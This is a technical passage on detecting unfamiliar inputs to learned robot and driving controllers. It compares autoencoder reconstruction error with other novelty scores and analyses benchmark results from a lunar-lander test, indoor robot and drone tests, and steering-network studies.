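In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench, a lunar-lander benchmark that compares autoencoders with other detectors. They trained the detectors on 30 ordinary flights. For each of nine disturbances, they then scored 20 flights of up to 500 steps, with the disturbance starting at step 166.

The table covers the five detectors with the highest average AUC. Its third column gives the share of undisturbed steps that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of disturbed ones. An uninformative detector would flag about 95% of them. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the disturbance to the first alarm, with each detector's threshold set from ordinary flights. A flight with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

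| Basis of the novelty score | Average AUC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Rarity of the state in ordinary flights | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |

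The autoencoder would have to flag two thirds of undisturbed steps to catch 95% of disturbed ones. The next-state predictor had the best AUC but was very slow to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score on ordinary flights kept out of its training. For a robot that needs time to hand over control, the window of recent steps looks like the better choice, because it had nearly the same AUC and less than a fifth of the delay.

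Scores can drift as a normal flight goes on, so the researchers compared each disturbed score with the score at the same step of an undisturbed flight. One detector had an AUC of 0.901 when they compared the later part of each flight with the earlier part, but only 0.539 when they matched the steps, so it had mostly been detecting that time had passed. A navigation test in which the crashes always come late in a run could mislead a developer in the same way.

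The benchmark labels every step after the disturbance starts as one the detector should flag, whether the lander crashes or touches down gently. For five of the nine disturbances, including added noise, missing readings and delayed readings, the benchmark alters only the recorded sensor readings, after the flight is over. The controller never received the altered readings, so they could not have affected the landing, yet a detector that ignores them scores lower.

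The other four disturbances do act during the flight. One is a stuck engine, and the rest change how far the lander moves at each step. A controller might still compensate for a small change and land safely, but an alarm would count as correct anyway.

The benchmark also uses no images, so it can't show how an autoencoder would respond to foliage or new wallpaper. But its flight records include the reward at each step, and the lander's score measures how well it flew. For the four disturbances that act during flight, researchers could relabel the runs by outcome and test whether any of the eight detectors predicts a bad landing.

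## Dangerous inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs well

A false alarm only delays the robot, but a dangerous scene with a low reconstruction error may lead to a crash. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such a scene is a poor remedy, because it would also flag the many familiar images with errors at least as large.

### Small obstacles in large images

Mean squared error averages over the whole image, so a small obstacle has little influence on it. Suppose the image has 60 by 160 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and an obstacle covers 10 by 10 of them. If the autoencoder leaves the obstacle out of its copy, so that each of those 100 pixels is wrong by 0.5, the obstacle adds

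100 × 0.5² / 9,600 = 0.0026

to the mean squared error.

An obstacle can raise the reconstruction error without setting off the alarm, because the error also varies between familiar images. Suppose the error on familiar images follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002. The 99th-percentile threshold is then 0.0147. If the obstacle raises the error of a typical image only to 0.0126, the alarm misses it in about 85% of images and detects it only when the rest of the image was already harder than usual to reconstruct.

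Halving the robot's distance to the obstacle doubles the obstacle's width and height in the image, which quadruples its contribution to the error. If the obstacle covers 10 by 10 pixels from 8 metres away, the error for a typical image exceeds the threshold at about 6 metres, which is too late for a robot that needs 7 metres to stop.

A better autoencoder could help by making the errors on familiar images more uniform. If their standard deviation were 0.001 instead of 0.002, the threshold would fall to 0.0123, and the error on a typical image with the obstacle would just exceed it. But a more capable network might also reconstruct the obstacle well.

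Changing the score is more promising. A local score is the largest error among the blocks of an image. With 96 blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, an obstacle that fills one block adds 0.25 to that block's error. If the blocks vary independently, the standard deviation of a single block's error is about 0.02, so the obstacle raises the error by 13 standard deviations instead of 1.3.

But scoring blocks separately gives every familiar image 96 chances to cause a false alarm. If developers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of block errors, about 62% of familiar images will have at least one block above it. Reducing this to 1% requires a threshold that only one familiar block in about 9,600 exceeds, which is 0.083 if block errors also follow a bell curve. An obstacle that straddles four blocks raises the error in each to only about 0.07, so the alarm would miss it unless the blocks overlapped.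 Real block errors also have a longer tail than a bell curve. A block full of the blurred, sunlit hedge described earlier has an error of 0.09, so a local score makes the problem with foliage worse.

In their 2021 tests on indoor robots and drones, Mantegazza and colleagues compared a whole-frame score with scores from smaller patches. They gave the autoencoder 64-by-64-pixel patches from 512-by-512-pixel frames, which they either left at full size or shrank by a factor of 2, 4 or 8. At a factor of 8, one patch covers the whole frame. The table gives the AUC for five kinds of anomaly.

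| Anomaly | Whole frame | Patches, frame shrunk by 4 | Patches, frame shrunk by 2 | Patches at full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Screws on the floor | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Tape across the path | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Mist | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The whole-frame score was no better than chance for the cable, the screws and the tape. Scoring patches instead helped clearly with puddles and somewhat with the cable, but it made the tape harder to detect. The researchers averaged the patch scores, so the other patches still diluted a high score from a patch containing an obstacle. Using the 70th to 80th percentile of the patch scores worked slightly better than the average, but the paper doesn't report results for the maximum.

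A distance sensor can detect an obstacle however few pixels the obstacle covers in the camera image, but it can miss other hazards. *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) lists some that even an ideal depth sensor would miss, including puddles, smoke and a wet tunnel ceiling. The paper also describes flying a drone towards a thin tape that its obstacle sensors would not have detected. The camera-based anomaly detector detected the tape, and the drone stopped and turned back. That detector scored the latent code instead of the pixel error, and a single flight isn't enough to establish how often it would succeed.

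### Images far from the training data

An autoencoder may also rebuild a large and obvious change, as the linear example with the brightly lit wall showed. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that, for any linear autoencoder and any distance, some input lies at least that far from all the training data and still has zero reconstruction error. They construct such an input by starting at the edge of the training data's projection onto the learned subspace and moving outwards within that subspace.

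Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose that every training example is a pair of equal numbers between 1 and 3. A simple autoencoder can add the two numbers, apply the ReLU and output half of the result for each number. It reconstructs both (2, 2) and (100, 100) perfectly. It has a larger error on (2, 3), which it reconstructs as (2.5, 2.5), even though (2, 3) is much closer to the training data than (100, 100) is.

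In larger networks, each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. Bouman and Heskes suggest that beyond the edge of the training data the units stop switching, so the whole network acts like a linear one and can extrapolate as a linear network does. They trained small networks on two-dimensional data, such as a single cluster of 100 points, and mapped the reconstruction error around it. Well outside the cluster, they found an area where the error was lower than in much of the area the training points occupied.

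Sigmoid functions, which level off for large positive and negative inputs, largely prevented this. When the training data formed two separate clusters, however, the sigmoid network had low error in a strip between them, where there was no data. Sigmoids also make deep networks harder to train.

The researchers then trained an image autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. To look for unfamiliar images that it reconstructs well, they decoded a grid of codes into images and passed each image through the autoencoder. One of these images shared some features with the digits but didn't look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s also reconstructed a mixture of the two digits well, with an error of 0.022 against a minimum of 1.61 in training. No threshold could flag either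 image without also flagging every image its network was trained on.

These results prove that blind spots exist, but they don't show that a robot is likely to encounter one. The decoder generated the images, so they were already close to what the network can produce, and a camera would be very unlikely to record them by chance. Pixel brightness also has an upper limit, so a real image can't move outwards indefinitely. Not every network had blind spots. They depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. This is awkward for a developer, because two autoencoders with the same design and training data may have different blind spots, and testing on familiar images won't reveal them.

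Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for blind spots before relying on an autoencoder. A grid search is practical when the code has two numbers but not when it has 16 or more. For larger codes, they suggest starting from one code and adjusting it step by step to lower the reconstruction error of the decoded image. Finding a blind spot would be a good reason to retrain, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove there are none.

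Changes to the autoencoder can reduce the problem. One approach adds a memory of familiar patterns, which limits what the network can reconstruct, but according to Bouman and Heskes it also makes reconstruction much worse. They think training that restricts reconstruction outside the familiar data is more promising.

A score based on the latent code could catch inputs whose codes lie far outside the usual range, but it wouldn't reliably catch the mixture of 0 and 1, whose code lay on the border between the two digits. The practical gain also seems modest. On the three datasets from the 2021 robot tests, the code-based detector in the 2022 drone paper had AUCs of 0.86, 0.93 and 0.72, compared with 0.82, 0.90 and 0.74 for whole-frame reconstruction error.

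Examples of real anomalies help more. In their 2022 corridor tests with 16 types of anomaly, Mantegazza and colleagues raised the AUC of a code-based score from 0.73 to 0.80 by including known anomalies in training. Just 64 anomalous frames raised it to 0.75. But most of the improvement was on the types used in training. Detection of other types improved only slightly, and only when the training set included more than six types, so the method does little for dangers nobody foresaw.

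### Fog, blank walls and other plain images

An autoencoder can reconstruct a plain image more accurately than any familiar one. As an extreme case, suppose the training images are random noise around medium grey. A short code can't store the noise, so the autoencoder learns to output plain grey every time. All the familiar images then have large errors, while a plain grey image, which looks like none of them, has zero error.

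Fog reduces a scene's contrast by mixing each pixel with the brightness of the fog. If only 30% of the original contrast remains, the squared error from blurred detail such as leaves falls to 9% of its usual value. The reconstruction of the 10-by-10-pixel obstacle, which was off by 0.5 per pixel in clear air, is now off by 0.15 and adds only 0.0002 to the mean squared error. Fog can therefore hide an obstacle from the controller while lowering the reconstruction error that triggers the alarm.

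In the robot tests, the autoencoder reconstructed small patches of mist well. The local score at full resolution had an AUC of 0.10, meaning that a misty frame scored as more familiar than a normal one nine times out of ten. The whole-frame score reached an AUC of 0.95 because the autoencoder couldn't reproduce the large-scale shape of the mist. Replacing a whole-frame score with a local one to catch small obstacles could therefore make a robot miss hazards like mist. A robot could use both and respond to either, but it would then have two sources of false alarms.

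In 2020, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with a whole-image score. They trained an autoencoder on images of city streets, and it reconstructed images of a plain indoor track with lower error than images of those streets.

Researchers have studied this bias more thoroughly in models that estimate the likelihood of an image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Three kinds of model, including a VAE, assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

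One of the models was Glow, which converts an image reversibly into a code of the same length and can calculate its likelihood exactly. The paper reports likelihood in bits per pixel value, with lower numbers for more likely images. New animal and vehicle photographs averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house number therefore had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical familiar photograph. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

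Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the result to the simplicity of the images. When they compared 12 datasets using a model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. They then simplified noise images in stages by averaging pixels over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose at each stage.

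To correct for this, they measured complexity by how small a file a lossless compression program could make from the image. Their novelty score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where p(x) is the likelihood and L(x) is the length of the compressed file, with both terms divided by the number of pixel values. A plain image has a short file, so the formula subtracts little and the score stays high. With Glow, the correction raised the AUC from 0.024 to 1.000 for single-colour images and from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers. It was less useful when the unfamiliar images were about as complex as the familiar ones. With another model, the AUC for one set of varied photographs fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

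Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The most likely image need not look like a typical one. In the noise example, plain grey is the most likely single image, but hardly any noise image looks like it. They therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical of familiar data, and treat a likelihood that is too high as suspicious too. Serrà and colleagues point out that this test needs a batch of inputs of the same kind. A robot could use its most recent frames as the batch, but this would add some delay.

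*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer type of model that generates images by removing noise step by step. To address this bias, it proposes another likelihood score corrected for complexity.

None of these experiments measured reconstruction error. Glow is reversible, so it can recover any image perfectly, which would make its reconstruction error useless as a novelty score. In Yong and Brintrup's similar test with house numbers, autoencoders had AUCs of around 0.7 to 0.85, far better than Glow's 0.083. Reconstruction error may therefore be less biased towards simple images than likelihood is, although the mist and the indoor track show that it still has some of this bias.

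The simplest change for a robot would be a two-sided alarm, which sounds when the error is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. Cai and Koutsoukos's alarm sounds only for high error. A two-sided alarm would catch a blank wall if the robot had rarely faced one in familiar driving. It could still miss fog if the lost detail lowered the error by about as much as the unfamiliar haze raised it. Dividing the error by the amount of detail in the image partly corrects for plain images being easier to reconstruct. Feng and colleagues use a similar method for fog.

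A better autoencoder is unlikely to help, since almost any network can easily reconstruct plain images. Adding lidar can help with a blank wall because it measures the distance to the wall directly. Fog shortens lidar's range too, but the robot can at least detect this and slow down.

### Changes too small to see

The controller sometimes fails on a normal-looking image because its output is extremely sensitive to small changes in the input. In a 2020 example, Chen and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to shift the predicted steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees. The attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the steering error, then changes the pixel by a fixed amount ε in that direction. Here, ε was only 0.001.

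Such a tiny change works because all the pixels turn the steering in the same direction. In an image of 9,600 pixels, each needs to contribute only 0.0027 degrees on average to turn the wheel by 26 degrees. If the directions were random, most of these contributions would cancel and the angle would typically change by about 0.3 degrees, so ordinary camera noise of this size poses little danger.

The attack has almost no effect on the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder's copy stays the same and the original mean squared error is e, the new error is at most

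e + 2ε√e + ε²

With e = 0.010 and ε = 0.001, the increase is at most 0.0002, a tenth of the standard deviation assumed earlier for familiar images. If the attack pattern is unrelated to the existing errors in the copy, the middle term is close to zero and the increase is about 0.000001, while the small obstacle added 2,600 times as much.

This attack would be hard to carry out on a real road. An ordinary camera records 256 brightness levels, which are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding would erase most changes of 0.001. The attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the camera had recorded them and know the weights of the steering network.

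Natural changes can cause a milder version of the same problem. When Chen and colleagues brightened road images, the steering predictions got worse, but the reconstruction errors gave little sign of a change.

Improving the autoencoder wouldn't solve this. An increase of 0.000001 in reconstruction error would stand out only if the errors on all familiar images were nearly identical. Even then, the autoencoder couldn't distinguish an attack from random noise of the same size, which is mostly harmless. A useful score has to depend on the steering network, because the danger comes from how that network responds to the image.

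A second sensor could help if the attacker can't also alter its data. For example, the robot could compare the steering command with the free space measured by lidar. It could also reject sudden jumps in the steering angle without any extra sensor, though an attacker could evade this check by changing the angle gradually.

### Familiar images with unfamiliar consequences

In the last kind of missed danger, the image is normal because the camera can't detect what has changed. Transparent ice leaves a road looking much the same, but if it limits braking deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the braking distance of the car in the earlier stopping example would increase from 52 metres to 312. A car whose brakes have failed also receives normal images until it should have slowed down. So does a robot that enters a familiar corridor at twice the speed it used in training, since a single sharp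 image contains no information about speed.

The score depends only on the image, so two situations with identical images always have identical scores. A better autoencoder or a different score computed from the same image cannot distinguish them.

Speed is the easiest of these to monitor because most robots already measure it. It would be better to check separately whether the learned controller has had enough training at the current speed than to add speed to the autoencoder's input. As with a small obstacle, an error in one number among 9,600 pixels would barely change the average reconstruction error.

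A monitor can detect ice or failed brakes by predicting how the robot should respond to a command and comparing the prediction with what happens. If the controller brakes hard but the accelerometer registers almost no deceleration, something is wrong, even if the road looks normal.

Mittag and colleagues' lunar-lander benchmark tested this idea on position and motion data instead of images. One disturbance multiplied the lander's movement at each step by a constant to imitate a change in mass, friction or engine power. The table shows how well next-state prediction error separated disturbed flights from normal ones.

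| Movement multiplied by | AUC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 17% |

The detectors caught large changes fairly easily but did little better than guessing on a change of 15%. When the disturbance acted only while the main engine was firing, the best of the eight detectors had an AUC of just 0.636. A stuck engine was easier to detect, with a best AUC of 0.919. That score measured how rare the lander's state was in ordinary flights. It didn't use the commands, but it could still detect the fault because the lander soon ended up in unusual positions.

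The next-state predictor was again slow to raise an alarm. For the largest change in movement, it took an average of 297 steps, while the detector based on statistics of recent steps took an average of 27 and had an only slightly lower AUC of 0.899.

Even a fast monitor of this kind can't detect a fault until the robot does something that reveals it. A car can cruise over ice for a long time while its motion matches the prediction, then fail to slow down at the first corner. A thermometer could warn of possible ice earlier, and a pressure sensor could detect some brake failures before the driver or controller needs the brakes. The car could also brake lightly on a straight, empty stretch of road to test its grip before the corner.

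## Tying the error to what the controller uses

An autoencoder that works separately from the learned controller weights every pixel equally, whether or not the pixel affects the driving. Designers have tried several ways to connect the novelty score to the driving. The two networks can share hidden units, or the autoencoder can reconstruct a filtered image that shows only what affects the steering. A detector can also learn from a few labelled hazards which differences matter, or compare the controller's outputs instead of pixels.

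Many tests of these designs show only that the score separates two datasets. A stronger test uses images that are all familiar, or all unfamiliar, and checks whether the score is higher on the images where the controller makes larger errors.

### Sharing hidden units with the driving network

Reconstruction error was used on a road vehicle before the 1995 work of Japkowicz and colleagues. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) started from a small neural network that steered a test vehicle using images of 30 by 32 pixels. A much smaller layer of hidden units connected the network's 960 inputs to its 30 steering outputs and learned to encode features such as the position of the road edges. Pomerleau added 960 outputs that reconstructed the image from the same hidden units, so the same values determined both the steering and the reconstruction. Training took about three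 minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile and the camera recorded several hundred images.

Instead of squared error, he used the correlation between the pixels of the image, I, and those of the copy, R:

ρ = (average of I×R − average of I × average of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. It doesn't change if every pixel of the image or the copy becomes brighter by the same amount, or if the contrast rises or falls. Pomerleau chose this measure because brightness and contrast can vary even in familiar places.

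He tested it on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. The network had learned to drive only on single-lane paths. The steering error was the difference between the network's steering curvature and a person's at the same point. The correlation between steering error and reconstruction error was 0.92.

Part of this correlation may come from the change of road. Suppose both errors were low on the path and high on the street, but varied independently of each other on each road. The correlation would still be 0.92 if each error's average differed between the two roads by about seven times its standard deviation on either one. Pomerleau describes the two curves as nearly identical, which suggests a closer match than that, but he doesn't give a correlation for either road alone.

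The vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction error was lower, so its caution increased gradually, as in the 2015 planner of Richter and colleagues. It could also run several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and steer with the one that had the lowest error. In this way it drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. To choose a network, the reconstruction error only has to identify the type of road, so this success is weaker evidence that it tracks steering errors.

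Sharing hidden units doesn't prevent alarms on harmless changes. In the four-pixel corridor, the poster would leave the shared code and the steering unchanged, but the copy would still lack the poster. Pomerleau's measure would give an error of 0.57, compared with 0 for a perfect copy.

Training the code for steering alone wouldn't help either. The controller in that corridor needs only the difference in brightness between the walls. A code that held just this number would be the same for two bright walls as for two dark ones, so the best linear copy of the familiar image (3,3,3,3) would be (0,0,0,0). The squared error would be 36, twice the error caused by the poster.

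The shared units therefore have to store details that the steering doesn't need, which Pomerleau calls a potentially serious shortcoming. He saw no loss of driving performance in his tests, but suggested giving the copying task its own hidden units if one appeared. This would be close to the separate autoencoder that Richter and Roy later used. He left open whether the error would then still predict steering mistakes.

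Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, made steering part of a VAE's latent code. One of the code's 25 numbers learns to match the curvature of a human driver's path, and the decoder rebuilds the image from all 25. Training minimises

0.033 × squared steering error + 0.1 × absolute reconstruction error + 0.001 × KL divergence

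Here the second task did make steering less accurate. The steering loss on validation images was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for a similar network trained only to steer.

To compute the novelty score, the system draws 20 codes for each image and decodes them into 20 copies. For every pixel, it divides the difference between the image and the average copy by the standard deviation of the copies, then averages the results. A mismatch therefore counts for more where the copies agree. They disagreed most around nearby vehicles, the distant horizon and roadside snow. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the score less sensitive to distant detail, but also to nearby vehicles, which matter for safety.

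Amini and colleagues collected about four hours of driving around Boston and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on daytime training images. The detector flagged 97% of night images and all images affected by a camera fault. They did not report steering errors for these images, so the test shows only that the score can be used to detect night and a camera fault.

The model's average uncertainty was 0.017 on the test images with the worst steering predictions, about 18 times the 0.00093 on those with the best. But this appears to be the uncertainty of the steering value in the autoencoder's latent code, not the pixel score that flagged the night images. It also rose with the sharpness of the bend. Sharp bends were rare in the data and less of the road ahead was visible in them, so an alarm that sounded on sharp bends might have flagged poor steering predictions nearly as well.

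### Copying a saliency map

A saliency map shows how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. In 2019, Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder to copy such maps instead of camera images. After the steering network processes an image, VisualBackProp makes the map by combining the activity of the network's deep layers, which is more relevant to the output, with that of its early layers, which has finer detail. Clouds and shop signs that don't affect the steering should be dark in the map and so add little to the reconstruction error.

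The maps depend on what the steering network has learned. Maps from a properly trained network picked out the edge of the road, but maps from a network trained on random steering angles did not. The error of an autoencoder that reconstructs these maps therefore depends on the controller as well as the scene.

Each map has 60 by 160 values. The autoencoder reduces these 9,600 values through a layer of 64 units to a code of 16, then rebuilds the map through another layer of 64. Training maximises structural similarity (SSIM) between map and copy, and the same measure serves as the familiarity score. It compares patches of 11 by 11 pixels:

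SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² its variance, and σ_xy the covariance between the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical patches and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The brightened and noisy road images from the earlier example had nearly the same squared error, but the brightened one had a structural similarity to the original of 0.98 and the noisy one only 0.64. A single patch shows where the difference comes from. Suppose its average brightness is 0.5 and its standard deviation 0.1. Making every pixel 0.1 brighter and adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 both give a mean squared error of 0.01. If we ignore the constants, then

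- after brightening, SSIM = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.98
- after adding noise, SSIM = 2 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.67

Brightening changes only the average, while the noise doubles the variance without adding to the covariance.

Structural similarity also limits the influence of fine detail. If the autoencoder reconstructs a patch of leaves as plain grey, the covariance is 0 and the patch scores about 0, no matter how much contrast the leaves have. A blurred hedge that fills 5% of the image can lower the average similarity by only about 0.05, whereas under squared error the same hedge outweighed the rest of the image.

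The main test used Udacity street scenes as the familiar images and images of the indoor track as the unfamiliar ones. The average similarity was about 0.7 for maps of new street images and almost 0 for maps of the track. Using maps instead of images improved the separation even with squared error, and structural similarity improved it further. Structural similarity also separated noisy street images from clean ones, which squared error could not do, but the gap was smaller because lane markings were still visible in the maps of the noisy images.

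None of these tests measured steering error. The similarities of 0.98 and 0.64 compare altered images with an original, not maps with their copies, so they illustrate the measure but are weak evidence of the detector's accuracy.

The method assumes that an unfamiliar image produces a garbled map. This assumption can fail if the steering network responds to something unfamiliar as if it were familiar. For example, the black lines that Cai and Koutsoukos painted on the road might look much like lane markings in the map, and the autoencoder would then copy the map well.

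A saliency map contains only what the controller uses, so it may omit an obstacle that the controller should respond to but doesn't. If the controller learned to steer on empty roads by following the edges, its map of a road with a traffic cone may show two edges and no cone. The cone would then be missing from the autoencoder's input and couldn't raise the reconstruction error. An autoencoder that reconstructed the whole image would have some chance of detecting it. The indoor track can't test for this problem because nearly everything in the image differs from a street.

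### Predicting the steering error

In 2020, Chen and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a second network that predicts the size of the steering error. Its inputs are the saliency map and ten numbers from the last hidden layer of the steering network. Its training targets are easy to obtain because the driving recordings include the human driver's steering angles.

A steering network makes few large errors on its own training images, so those images alone would give the error predictor few examples of bad steering. The researchers therefore altered each batch of images with the fast gradient sign method, at 20 times the strength of the attack that shifted the steering by 26 degrees. They trained the error predictor on both the original and the altered images, but the steering network only on the originals.

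They compared this detector with autoencoders and VAEs, each trained on either images or saliency maps. The first comparison used three driving datasets, paired so that each served as the familiar dataset against each of the other two. In 28 of the 30 results (five detectors on six pairs), the detector flagged either every unfamiliar image or none. This suggests that the detectors were responding to something shared by a whole dataset, such as its scenery. The researchers report that the new detector did as well as the others on this test.

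The second comparison used attacked images. With autoencoders trained on camera images, the reconstruction errors of attacked and ordinary images overlapped too much to distinguish the two groups. Saliency maps reduced the overlap, but much of it remained. The error predictor separated the groups clearly, though it had trained on attacks of the same kind. The separation was worse without that training, and also worse without the saliency maps or when the two networks were trained one after the other.

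Brightened images are a fairer test because brightening was not part of the training procedure. As brightness increased, the steering error and the predicted error both rose, while the autoencoders' errors barely changed. This supports the method, but a score that measured only brightness would have risen too. The results don't show whether, among images brightened by the same amount, the predictor gave higher scores to those with worse steering.

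The finding also weakens one argument for structural similarity, which is that it avoids unnecessary alarms because it barely changes when images get brighter. Those alarms are unnecessary only if the steering network still steers well on the brighter images.

The error predictor is also a neural network trained on roads. Given a saliency map from a wood, its output may be as arbitrary as the steering angle, and it could predict a small error. Reconstruction error has the advantage of being measured directly against the camera image. A cautious designer could use both and accept the extra false alarms.

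### Adding a few labelled hazards

In *GONet*, Hirose, Sadeghian and colleagues (2018) wanted a wheeled indoor robot to recognise places where it couldn't drive safely. Safe examples were easy to collect. If the robot kept moving at 0.3 metres per second or more for 2.4 seconds, the image from the middle of that period counted as safe. For unsafe examples, the researchers carefully positioned the robot near obstacles and dangerous places such as stairs.

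GONet first generates a safe-looking counterpart of each camera image. Its generator learned only from safe images, competing against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. An encoder finds the code from which the generator produces the closest match to the camera image. In the counterpart, obstacles are often blurred and closed passages tend to appear open.

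A small classifier then predicts whether the robot can proceed. It receives the pixel differences between the image and its counterpart, the differences between the features the discriminator extracts from each, and the features of the image itself. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with these inputs on 400 safe and 400 unsafe images from buildings not used for training.

| Basis of the decision | Labelled training images | Accuracy |
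|---|---|---|
| Squared error of an ordinary autoencoder | safe images only | 64.25% |
| Pixel error of GONet's counterpart | safe images only | 72.50% |
| The same pixel differences, with learned weights | 400 safe, 400 unsafe | 85.38% |
| Differences between features | 400 safe, 400 unsafe | 91.63% |
| Features of the image alone | 400 safe, 400 unsafe | 92.25% |
| All three inputs | 400 safe, 400 unsafe | 94.25% |

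The ordinary autoencoder, built to follow Richter and Roy's approach, was not much better than guessing, which would be right half of the time. The safe and unsafe images came from the same buildings, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising a new building. This test is much better evidence than a comparison of two datasets, although it measures danger in the scene rather than the controller's mistakes. For example, a closed door counts as unsafe even if the controller would have turned away from it.

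The second and third rows use the same pixel differences. Labels raised accuracy by 13 percentage points because the classifier could learn which differences matter. In a later version of GONet, the most influential pixels were at the bottom of the image, where the camera sees the floor in front of the robot.

The counterpart adds little once labels are available. Using the image's features alone gave 92.25% accuracy on the 800 images, and adding both comparisons gained only 16 more correct classifications. The method also needs few labels, reaching 89% accuracy with 100 labelled images.

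A version that also used previous frames stopped a remote-controlled robot before it fell down stairs or hit glass walls, both of which a laser scanner can miss. This version missed a computer mouse similar in colour to the carpet and stopped too late for a tangled wire. Strong shadows caused unnecessary stops. Labels therefore reduced the problems with small obstacles and lighting but did not eliminate them.

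Mantegazza and colleagues used labelled anomalies differently in the 2022 corridor tests, where they raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.80. Their score comes from a normalizing flow, a network that reversibly transforms an image's latent code z into a point m(z), so that the codes of normal images together form a standard bell curve. The density of a code is then

p(z) = p₀(m(z)) × |det(∂m/∂z)|

where p₀ is the density of the bell curve and the determinant corrects for how much the transformation stretches the space around z. The novelty score is L(z) = −log p(z). To use the labelled anomalies, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

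max(0, 100 + L(normal) − L(anomaly))

The penalty is zero once an anomaly scores at least 100 higher than a normal image. It pushes known anomalies away from normal images without requiring future anomalies to resemble them. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels reached only 0.73, no better than the flow without any labels. With fewer than 64 labelled anomalies, the classifier was clearly worse than the flow.

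The labels in this dataset mark anything unusual, including puddles that endanger the robot and harmless pieces of hanging cellophane. The AUC of 0.80 therefore measures how well the method detects unusual things, whether or not a controller would have trouble with them. A developer could instead label only scenes where the controller failed, which should make the score follow control errors more closely, but the paper doesn't test this.

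*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter, 2020) compared several detectors that judge whether a legged robot can cross the ground. A normalizing flow also did best in these outdoor tests, with an AUC above 0.95 using colour, depth and surface normals. According to Mantegazza and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder came close behind.

That result is very different from the autoencoder's 64% in the GONet test. A likely reason is that the legged robot's dataset consists of patches of ground, while GONet's images show the whole scene. Cropping the image to the ground removes ceilings, posters and shop signs without a saliency map. The crop also stays the same when the controller makes a mistake, so the autoencoder's input still includes a strange object on the ground even if the controller ignores it. But cropping leaves the robot with no warning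 of a cable at head height, and it works only if designers know beforehand where the dangers will appear.

### Comparing the controller's outputs

The most direct way to ignore irrelevant pixels is to run the learned component on both the image and its reconstruction, then compare the two outputs. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang tested this on handwritten digits in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021). They first repeated an experiment by Richter and Roy in which an autoencoder trained on digits flagged letters as unfamiliar. In the repeat, the autoencoder flagged all 100 letters and none of 100 digits. They then removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training set and tested whether the detectors would flag them.

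| Detector | Known digits flagged (of 100) | Unknown digits flagged (of 100) | Letters flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, code of 50 numbers | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Squared error, code of 7 numbers in a larger network | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Low confidence of the digit classifier | 3 | 86 | 31 |
| Different classes for image and copy | 20 | 100 | 100 |

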